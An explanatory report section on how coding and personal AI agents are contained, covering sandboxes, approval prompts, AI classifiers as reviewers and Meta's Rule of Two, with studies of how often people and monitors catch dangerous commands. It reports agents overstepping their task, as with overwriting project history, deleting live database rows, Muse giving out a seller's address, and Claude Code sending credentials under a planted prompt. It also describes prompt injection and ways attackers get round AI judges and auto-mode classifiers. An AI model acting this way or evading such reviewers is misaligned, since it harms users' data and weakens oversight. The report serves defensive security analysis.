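A sandbox needs operating system support and, on Linux, extra software. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, if either is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. Permission rules and prompts still apply, but there is no sandbox to limit the harm if someone approves the wrong command. A developer who misses the warning could keep approving commands, believing the sandbox will contain any mistake.

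An administrator can prevent this by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true, which makes Claude Code exit instead. Developers whose machines cannot run the sandbox then cannot use Claude Code. The sandbox does not run directly on Windows, for example, so developers there would have to use a Linux environment or a container, a separate environment with its own view of files and the network.

Codex is stricter about individual commands. On macOS, it refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce the chosen limits, and on Linux and Windows it refuses combinations of limits that it cannot support. But if Codex cannot download the rules that a company distributes through OpenAI's online service, and has no valid saved copy, it runs without them, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. Administrators can avoid depending on the download by installing the rules on each computer.

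### Codex's auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced auto-review, which sends requests to leave the sandbox to a second agent instead of the user. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that frequent approval prompts had made users less safe. Some switched to full access, and others approved commands they did not understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, a rule that covers almost any Python code.

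The second agent sees the conversation, relevant actions and their results, and the exact request, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It considers what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do. If it approves, the action runs. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and the first agent has to find a safer method or ask the user. Codex stops the first agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. If a review fails or takes too long, the action does not run. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

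Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask after the other three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, auto-review also approved 99.1%. This makes it convenient, but it is weak evidence of safety because users may have approved some of those requests carelessly. Artificial test cases in which the right answer was to refuse provide better evidence. Auto-review caught 90.3% of cases where an agent was overeager, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It caught 99.3% of cases where an attacker had hidden instructions in material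 the agent read, aiming to run malicious code or steal data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or tamper with data, the catch rate for hidden instructions fell to 90.2%, though they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

A miss rate of about one in ten would be high if auto-review were the only safeguard. Testers found ways to mislead it, so it is not a hard limit, and OpenAI does not expect such a system to offer guarantees. It also does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox, even harmful ones.

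Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer is useful because the first agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat the boundary as an obstacle. But the reviewer is also a Codex agent, so the two may share blind spots, as Yang's AI judges did.

Auto-review can also overrule the user. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more attempt, but the request goes back to the reviewing agent. The agent considers the user's approval but can still refuse if company policy does not let users override that kind of decision.

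### OpenAI's fixed outer limits

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company configures Codex for its own staff. Employees can choose a sandbox where Codex can only read files or one where it can also change files in approved folders. They cannot choose full access, because the company sets the permitted options in a requirements file that users cannot override. Codex can reach a list of expected websites, cannot reach certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

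Within those limits, OpenAI lets individual commands run outside the sandbox, but no employee can switch the sandbox off for everything the agent does. Auto-review decides on requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and some common commands, such as one that displays proposed code changes on GitHub, can run outside without any approval.

Other companies can add stricter rules. Their administrators can forbid particular commands or prevent the agent from reading particular files, and users cannot relax either restriction. If several rules apply to a command, Codex follows the most restrictive. A company can therefore block the actions it never wants and leave the rest to a reviewer.

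### Cowork and users who cannot judge a command

Whether a person should be able to waive a limit depends partly on whether they understand the request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company relied on approval prompts in Claude Code because most users are developers who can read commands. The company did not expect the same of users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, so it wanted a boundary for them that was "absolute and always-on".

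The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent could access only the folders the user had shared with it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether to enforce the limits for each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a tired user can lift them with a click. Cowork had no such process, so the agent had no way to request an exception.

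This meant that Cowork could not respond at all if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the part of the agent that plans and talks to the user outside the machine, but the code that the agent runs stayed inside. The company judged that this reduced security only slightly, since the virtual machine still limits what the code can reach.

Approval can also fail when the user has technical knowledge. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's defenses by tricking an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, which included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server among ordinary instructions. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. Asking the employee for approval might not have added much protection, because the employee had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access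 would work in such a case.

### How a sandbox can improve review

A sandbox can also help the person who answers the prompts. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command, file change or network connection, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue. It then added the sandbox, where commands could run without approval, and this reduced prompts by 84%.

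Suppose an agent produces 100 prompts a day and one of them is dangerous. If the sandbox removes 84 harmless prompts, the dangerous one is among 16 the user has to read instead of 100. The experiments with inspectors suggest that people check more carefully when problems are more common, so the user might be more likely to notice the dangerous one. However, Anthropic's figure shows only that users saw fewer prompts, so we can't tell from it whether they judged the remaining ones better.

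Anthropic has also used the sandbox to replace some human review in Claude Code. In auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt, even those that change project files. In Manual mode, the agent would have to ask before making the same changes with its file-editing tools. The main remaining risk is damage inside the sandbox, such as a command that overwrites a day's work. Developers can reduce that risk by saving versions of their files often, as OpenAI recommends for Codex.

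Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* treats the two kinds of safeguard as partly interchangeable. Anthropic instructs users who turn off approval prompts altogether to always run the agent inside a container, virtual machine or similar boundary around the whole program. If an AI model reviews the agent's actions instead, Anthropic recommends such a boundary for unattended work but does not require it.

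### The case for exceptions

Some common tools do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, including Docker, which runs programs in containers, and, on macOS, some tools for managing cloud services. Most database connections also fail. Without exceptions, developers who need these tools would have to run the commands themselves or stop using the sandbox. Abandoning the sandbox would be worse for security than an occasional approval, because it would remove the limits from every command.

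An approval for one command is also narrower than a standing exception. Claude Code lets users list commands to always run outside the sandbox, and an entry for all Docker commands would exempt everything Docker can do. Anthropic suggests listing only the commands the user needs. It also shows how to exempt a single script but still ask the user to approve each run.

Many commands need less than a full exception. If a build has to write to one extra folder, the user can add that folder to the sandbox's permitted locations. A command that uses the proxy may need only one more network address. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model can allow access to an address for one command, only until that command ends. This resembles the temporary increases that FINRA recommends for trading limits, except that no person has to approve the access.

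OpenAI similarly advises users to adjust the sandbox boundary if auto-review receives too many routine requests, instead of having the reviewer keep approving them. This reserves full exceptions for tools that cannot run inside the sandbox.

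## How many dangerous commands people catch in coding agents

If a user can let a command run outside the sandbox, the remaining protection depends on how often the user refuses dangerous commands. In a 2026 test, Anthropic found that people refused about one in seven. It then made an AI model the default reviewer in Claude Code, and gave the weakness of human review as a reason. In this case of control substitution, an automated safeguard replaced a person, which is the reverse of the earlier cases.

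### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For a study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never actually ran.

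The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. With so many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. Auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed only six of the commands that the testers caught.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would explain the testers' decline, but they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing them fewer prompts would probably not have been enough to make them good reviewers.

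### What the experiment can show

A tester in a throwaway environment has little reason to fear a command that deletes files, so a developer whose own project is at risk might read the same prompt more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The experiment cannot show which effect was larger, so 13.6% is an estimate for paid testers whose own work was not at risk, not for developers in general.

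Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. If so, the drop from 17% to 5% during a session overstates the effect of fatigue.

The comparison may also make auto mode look better than it is. If an inserted command had nothing to do with the tester's task, a model that compares each action with the user's request could easily spot it. Harm is harder to recognize when an agent goes too far in pursuing what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real actions of this kind, in which auto mode missed 17%, or about nine. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

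People do much better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026) analyzed a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, whereas Anthropic's testers each faced a single threat without warning. The game and the experiment differ in many other ways, but the gap fits the finding that inspectors miss more faults when they expect few.

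The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. For example, they blocked 45% of the time a routine command that clears out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that went beyond the task, such as reading a file of cloud passwords. The command they missed most was `npm run analyze`, which 65% approved. It runs a script stored in the project, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt, but most players apparently did not use that information.

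### Approval in everyday use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March 2026. This high rate does not prove that users are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still accept 99.9% of all prompts.

Anthropic contrasts this with the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, which users reject 39% of the time. This shows that users do refuse things they have read, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because a rejection may only mean that the user wants one part of the work done differently.

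Coding agents run many commands without asking anyone for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to approve certain shell commands automatically. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow everything run through a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad, because a Python program can do nearly anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all approval prompts.

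In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these decisions and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that careful review defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

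The participants volunteered and described their own behavior, so the figures probably overstate how careful they are. Even so, about 77% said they were selective, looking harder at requests to change files, delete them or gain higher privileges.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A company that used its staff's past approvals to decide which commands can skip review could exempt commands that staff approved only because they were tired or rushed.

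### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to turning approval prompts off, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most subscription plans, and has since done the same for every plan. Users can still choose manual approval.

When Claude wants to do something, Claude Code goes through these steps in order and stops at the first one that applies:

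1. It checks the rules that the user or company has written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule produces an approval prompt, and an allow rule usually lets the action run. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
2. It lets Claude read files and edit most files in the project folder.
3. It sends almost everything else to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block the action.

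If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If Claude is running unattended, the blocked action does not run and Claude continues with its other work.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic withholds the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the contents because they may include instructions hidden by an attacker.

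The March classifier had two stages: a quick first check that erred on the side of blocking, and a slower second check that reviewed only the actions the first had flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had flagged. On the 52 overeager actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

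In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and Claude might try to overwrite the project's history to do so, which the user hadn't asked for. Users who review commands themselves have an advantage here because they know what they meant by the request.

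### Hard denials

The user can override most of the classifier's blocks by asking for the exact action. According to Anthropic, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorize it to overwrite the project's history, but explicitly asking it to overwrite a particular branch does.

A hard denial is stricter because the classifier is supposed to block the action whatever the user says. The built-in example is sending private code or passwords to an outside destination, and companies can add others.

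Despite the name, this is not a hard limit. The user can leave auto mode with a keystroke and approve the action at a prompt, or run the command in a terminal. The classifier can also fail to recognize the action. A deny rule in a company's centrally managed settings comes closer to a hard limit, because Claude Code applies it before the classifier sees the action, and the user cannot override it in any mode.

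A company can also use ask rules to require a person's approval for certain actions, such as publishing code with `git push`. However, the rule matches only commands that begin with those words, so Claude could write the same command slightly differently and avoid the prompt. And since Claude Code stops at the first step that applies, the user's review seems to replace the classifier's check for that command rather than add to it. Given the testers' results, this might weaken protection unless the user reviews such commands with unusual care.

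After repeated blocks, the agent returns to manual approval, which also relies on a person but under better conditions. The user has seen few prompts and knows that the classifier has blocked several actions. These conditions are closer to the game, where players expected threats, than to Anthropic's experiment. The user may still dismiss the blocks as false alarms, particularly since Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about their company's systems.

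### Evidence on harm and attacks

To find out whether auto mode reduces harm, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

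This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live system might choose manual approval because the work is dangerous, which would raise the manual figure even if that person reviewed commands well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the risk in an ordinary session is probably much lower in both modes.

Anthropic also had outside firms attack the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the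 attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure is the miss rate for ordinary work.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. But even with no approval prompts or classifier, only 0.09% of attempts against those models succeeded on average. Nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves, so the test could not show much benefit from auto mode.

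The result also depended on which attacks were used. Later that month, the security researcher wunderwuzzi reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that a targeted attack on one of the same models in auto mode succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that a classifier was better than constant prompts but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment would still have got through. Willison also wanted independent confirmation of the prompt injection result, and doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious program disguised as a routine setup step. As a defense, Willison preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

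Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on, even though people caught so little in the experiment. But an engineer examining one planned change to a familiar system is in a very different position from a tester answering a fiftieth prompt. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for users who carefully check every action. The experiment suggests that few people do this for long, so a company that relies on such a reviewer should test whether the reviewer is still checking carefully.

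### Users who write their own rules

People could set an agent's permissions in advance instead of answering prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

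One group approved or refused every action. A second group received prompts only for the ten actions an AI reviewer referred to them, which included all seven that went too far. The third group began by writing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information).

The group that wrote rules did worst, blocking 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action and 54% in the group with an AI reviewer.

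The "never" setting works like a hard limit, but participants chose it for only 16 of their 140 rules. They chose "ask" for 114, which left the decision to their own later review. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran because of an "allow" rule.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. But some participants acted against their own stated wishes. In 56 cases, they had said before the simulated day began that they would "never" want the assistant to take similar actions, then wrote an "ask" rule anyway. When prompted, they approved 24 of those actions.

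Yan could not determine why people who wrote rules approved more. They might have felt protected by the rules and looked less closely (risk compensation), but the experiment did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control, which suggests that users may not notice when their protection has become weaker.

Yan assigned the last participants only to the group that wrote rules, although the result was similar without them. The categories were broad, so choosing "never" could block useful actions along with unwanted ones. A narrower option, such as allowing messages only to existing contacts, might have persuaded more people to set a firm limit.

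### Prompts that leave out the consequences

A person who reads every prompt can still approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't make the harm clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of AI agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. It attributes 105 of them at least partly to failures of user review. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information, such as what a script called `setup.py` would do to their files. A few reports involved both problems.

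Public reports cannot show what share of dangerous commands people catch, because people seldom write about the times a prompt prevented damage. The reports do suggest that skipped prompts cause more of the reported trouble than uninformative ones. Uninformative prompts can also lead to skipping, since users have less reason to keep answering prompts that tell them little.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would help. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file, then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so a reviewer could spot the problem only from the file's history.

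The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt displayed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
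| The same information, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the volunteer could see from the last kind of prompt that the attachment came from the full invoice rows, but still had to judge whether sending it would break the user's instructions.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but only 20 people used each kind of prompt, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Stating the consequence made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of these two prompts.

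Even with the best prompt, which stated the request's consequence, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests in a study where half the requests were harmful. Reviewers who rarely see a harmful request would probably miss more. At the speeds in the study, reviewing 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes with the consequence stated, compared with 27 minutes for short descriptions. Prompts that state the consequence are therefore better suited to a few important decisions than to every command.

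The software that traced each file's history could also block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test with scripted attacks, Hossain and colleagues found that blocking reduced the harmful actions one agent carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs. The agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 instead of 104 out of 120. The two tests are not directly comparable, but a company whose software can explain the danger to a reviewer should consider letting it block the worst cases itself.

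Better prompts may not help a reviewer whose skills have declined. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems weakens the judgment that oversight requires. They recommend pausing at important points, rotating reviewers and training people to recognize their own fatigue. These ideas are sensible and draw on automation research, but the researchers do not measure how much they would help reviewers catch dangerous commands from agents.

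Another approach is to let the agent work first and ask for approval before its changes become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It also records the effect of each command, so the agent can notice and undo its own mistakes. Agents corrected the problem in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage. In the other three, the damage stayed out of the real files, and the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less.

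The user still has to notice a bad change in the final review, but can see what happened to the files instead of predicting it from a command. That review can't undo a password leak, so the file system requires permission before an agent reads sensitive files.

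## Meta's Rule of Two and its exception for human approval

Designers can restrict what an agent is able to do instead of relying on a reviewer to catch harmful actions. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published on October 31, 2025, limits which powers an agent may combine, but makes an exception for agents that a person supervises. Under the rule, designers may therefore leave out the restriction because a person approves what the agent does.

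### Prompt injection

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as a single sequence of text. If a web page or email contains an outsider's instructions, the model may follow them as if the user had written them. Willison, who named this problem prompt injection, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by its source. Newer models resist prompt injection much better, but a targeted attack can still succeed, as one did against Claude Code's auto mode.

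### At most two of three properties

In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta advises developers to give an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input, such as web pages or email from strangers.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The worst attacks are possible only when an outsider's instructions can reach the agent and the agent has both access to something valuable and a way to leak or damage it. Meta's example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and answers messages. A spam email could contain instructions to forward private messages to the spammer. To prevent this, the developer could let the bot read email only from trusted senders, keep all sensitive data away from it, or let it send email only to trusted recipients. For the last option,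 Meta also accepts having a person approve each draft instead of restricting the recipients.

A session ends when the agent restarts without the text it has read so far. An agent that needs all three properties for a job can therefore sometimes split the job across sessions instead of relying on a reviewer, although this fails if the new session reads notes that carry the outsider's instructions. Another option that needs no reviewer is for the agent to change its properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent first searches the web with no access to internal systems, then permanently loses its ability to communicate outside when it gains that access.

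If an agent needs all three properties at once, Meta advises against letting it work autonomously. Such an agent "at a minimum requires supervision", through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta named the Rule of Two after an older rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. That rule, which Willison quotes in *Chromium Docs* (2025), lets programmers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A programmer whose code would combine all three has to use a safer language, run the code in a sandbox or stop handling untrustworthy input, and can't substitute human approval for these changes.

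### The travel assistant

Meta applies its rule to Email-Bot and three other imaginary agents, and people have a different part in each:

| Agent | What the design restricts | Automated restriction | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email-Bot (one option) | Changes and outside communication | Sends email only to trusted recipients | Can approve each draft instead |
| Travel assistant | Changes and outside communication | Opens only web addresses from trusted sources | Confirms every action |
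| Web research assistant | Access to private data and sensitive systems | Runs the browser in a sandbox without saved session data | Learns how the agent might share data |
| Internal coding agent | Untrusted input | Filters material by who wrote it | Can admit material the filter wrongly blocked |

The travel assistant searches the web, so it reads untrusted input, and it has the user's private information to book trips. If it were barred from changing anything, it could recommend a hotel but not reserve a room. Meta lets it make reservations and pay deposits as long as the user confirms each one, so the user's approval replaces that restriction.

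Opening a web page also counts as communicating with the outside, because the request can carry information to whoever runs the site. Meta lets the assistant open only addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it has put together itself. Meta mentions no way for the user to waive this restriction, so it works like a hard limit.

A hotel's web page might contain instructions to send the traveler's passport number to an outsider. The assistant might try to obey, but the software will block an address that did not come from a trusted source, even if the traveler isn't watching. If the page instead leads the assistant to reserve an overpriced room, only the traveler can stop the booking.

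This is a sensible division of work. A trip involves only a few bookings, and travelers know their own dates and budget. The same trip may involve hundreds of web requests, and few people could tell from a web address what information a request would disclose. But Meta could also have kept an automated restriction on bookings, such as a maximum deposit or a list of known travel companies, although the rule doesn't require one.

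Meta classifies the travel assistant as having only two of the properties, even though it can spend money once the user agrees. This undermines Meta's claim that following the framework "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks. The restriction on web addresses gives the same result every time, but the safeguard on bookings depends on whether the traveler reads the confirmation.

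For the coding agent, an automated safeguard mostly replaces human review. Its developers want few interruptions, so they filter what the agent reads instead of having someone approve what it does. A person can still let in material that the filter has blocked, much as a developer can allow a command to run outside a sandbox.

### Willison's lethal trifecta

The Rule of Two builds on an idea that Willison published in June 2025, the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak its user's data to an attacker. Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely, with no exception for agents that a person supervises. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison adds that the agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove.

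Willison reasons that attackers search for whatever a safeguard misses. A manager who catches 99% of honest billing errors has done a good job, because the rest are accidents and most are probably small. But an attacker can keep trying until something gets through, which is why Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in security. The professional testers refused only about one in seven dangerous commands, far below 99%.

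The trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers agents that could delete records or make payments. Willison welcomed this change in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), a commentary published two days after Meta's post. The commentary also discusses a study in which researchers got past 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. Willison concluded that, in the absence of reliable defenses, the Rule of Two was the best practical advice for building secure agents.

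The commentary quotes Meta's exception for supervised agents but does not discuss it, so Willison and Meta may disagree less than their rules suggest. They could also differ over what counts as removing a property. Under Meta's classification, an assistant that asks before each booking no longer has the power to change things, but on a strict reading of Willison's advice it still has that power, because the user could approve a booking with one careless click.

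Willison objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things might do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule counts access to any sensitive system, not just private ones, so an agent without that access can change only things that matter little, such as those inside a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk" but kept the exception for human approval as it was.

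### The case for the exception

Many useful agents need all three properties. An email assistant that ignores strangers cannot help with a new customer's inquiry, and one that cannot send anything leaves part of the work to its user. If Meta had ruled out such agents, some developers would probably have built them anyway. The exception at least gives those developers a condition to meet.

Meta also describes supervision as a minimum. It warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning, and it recommends defense in depth for the highest risks. It says the rule supplements least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access it needs. A designer who followed all this advice would keep automated limits as well as the reviewer.

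The weakness is that Meta does not specify what a designer should add to the minimum. A team can give its agent all three properties and still comply with the rule by putting a confirmation button in front of each action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent safeguards, lists 15 commercial systems that ask for approval while the agent is running, most of them for single commands or requests. Approval is therefore common, but neither the survey nor Meta's own examples, which are hypothetical, show that any company dropped a limit because of it.

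### When the same text misleads agent and reviewer

Prompt injection can mislead both an agent and its reviewer when the reviewer sees only the agent's summary. If a web page misleads the travel assistant into treating a hotel as cheap and well reviewed, the assistant will probably describe it that way, and the booking will look reasonable to the traveler.

Suppose, using invented figures, that dishonest pages mislead the assistant 5% of the time and the traveler normally misses 20% of bad bookings. If those failures were independent, 1% of the attempts would succeed. If the assistant's misleading description raised the traveler's miss rate to 80% in these cases, 4% would succeed.

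The restriction on web addresses is less vulnerable because the software checks where an address came from, regardless of how persuasive the page is. The restriction can still fail if a source the designers trusted returns a harmful address.

How closely the two failures are linked depends on where the reviewer gets information. Travelers know their destination, dates and budget without the assistant's help. If the confirmation screen takes the price and the payee's name directly from the booking instead of the assistant's summary, the traveler can compare them with that knowledge. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports that when 15 language models acted as approvers, a display designed to be trustworthy raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%, though people might respond differently.

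Meta's phrase "another reliable means of validation" could include an AI reviewer. In 2025, Meta still preferred human approval and conventional software restrictions, but it planned research on agents that would oversee other agents. An AI reviewer that reads the same text as the first agent can share its weakness, which is partly why Anthropic withholds web pages and files from auto mode's classifier. Security testers at the chipmaker NVIDIA found that attackers routinely get around AI judges. The testers recommend restrictions that work outside the model, such as blocking network access by default.

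An automated limit can also change the human reviewer's job. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a reviewer working alone and one working behind a monitor, a program that allowed only the actions a user's task required. When an attacker fully controlled the agent, the reviewer working alone failed, because the agent could keep making requests until the reviewer made a mistake. An automatic cap on requests helped but did not make up for the missing monitor.

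The monitor blocked all of the most severe actions, so having a person approve only those actions added nothing. The reviewer was useful for less severe actions that the software permitted but could not evaluate, such as filing a report that might be false. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed the reviewer's error rate and how quickly the reviewer would tire, so the simulation supports the general argument but does not measure how well people review.

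### Later guidance and Meta's own agent

Others have since given similar advice, without necessarily adopting Meta's rule. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, recommends sandboxes and least privilege. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a session for app developers, lists user confirmation as one protection against prompt injection. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a design proposal, is stricter than Meta's exception. It recommends approvals for high-impact operations, but only within automated rules, because approvals "are not substitutes for deterministic policy".

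Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Muse can read a user's email, use connected accounts and act for the user, so it seems to have all three properties. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Meta engineer Tarek Sheasha explains that the company designed the system assuming the agent might be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated environment and never sees the user's real credentials. All its contact with the outside world goes through a separate system called Sentinel, which the agent cannot override.

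Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user to approve it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's executives told Axios they were wary of approval fatigue, so Muse asks about more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized. This exceeds the Rule of Two's minimum because the user is not the only safeguard, but the outcome still depends on the user's judgment when Sentinel asks for approval.

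Approval in advance has a different weakness, because users may not foresee everything it covers. Later that month, Muse agreed on a price with a buyer on Facebook Marketplace, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup before the seller realized anyone was coming. Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on an authorization the seller had already given, and nothing suggested prompt injection. If Muse had needed a new confirmation before disclosing a home address, the seller could have refused.

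## Amazon's response to outages involving AI coding tools

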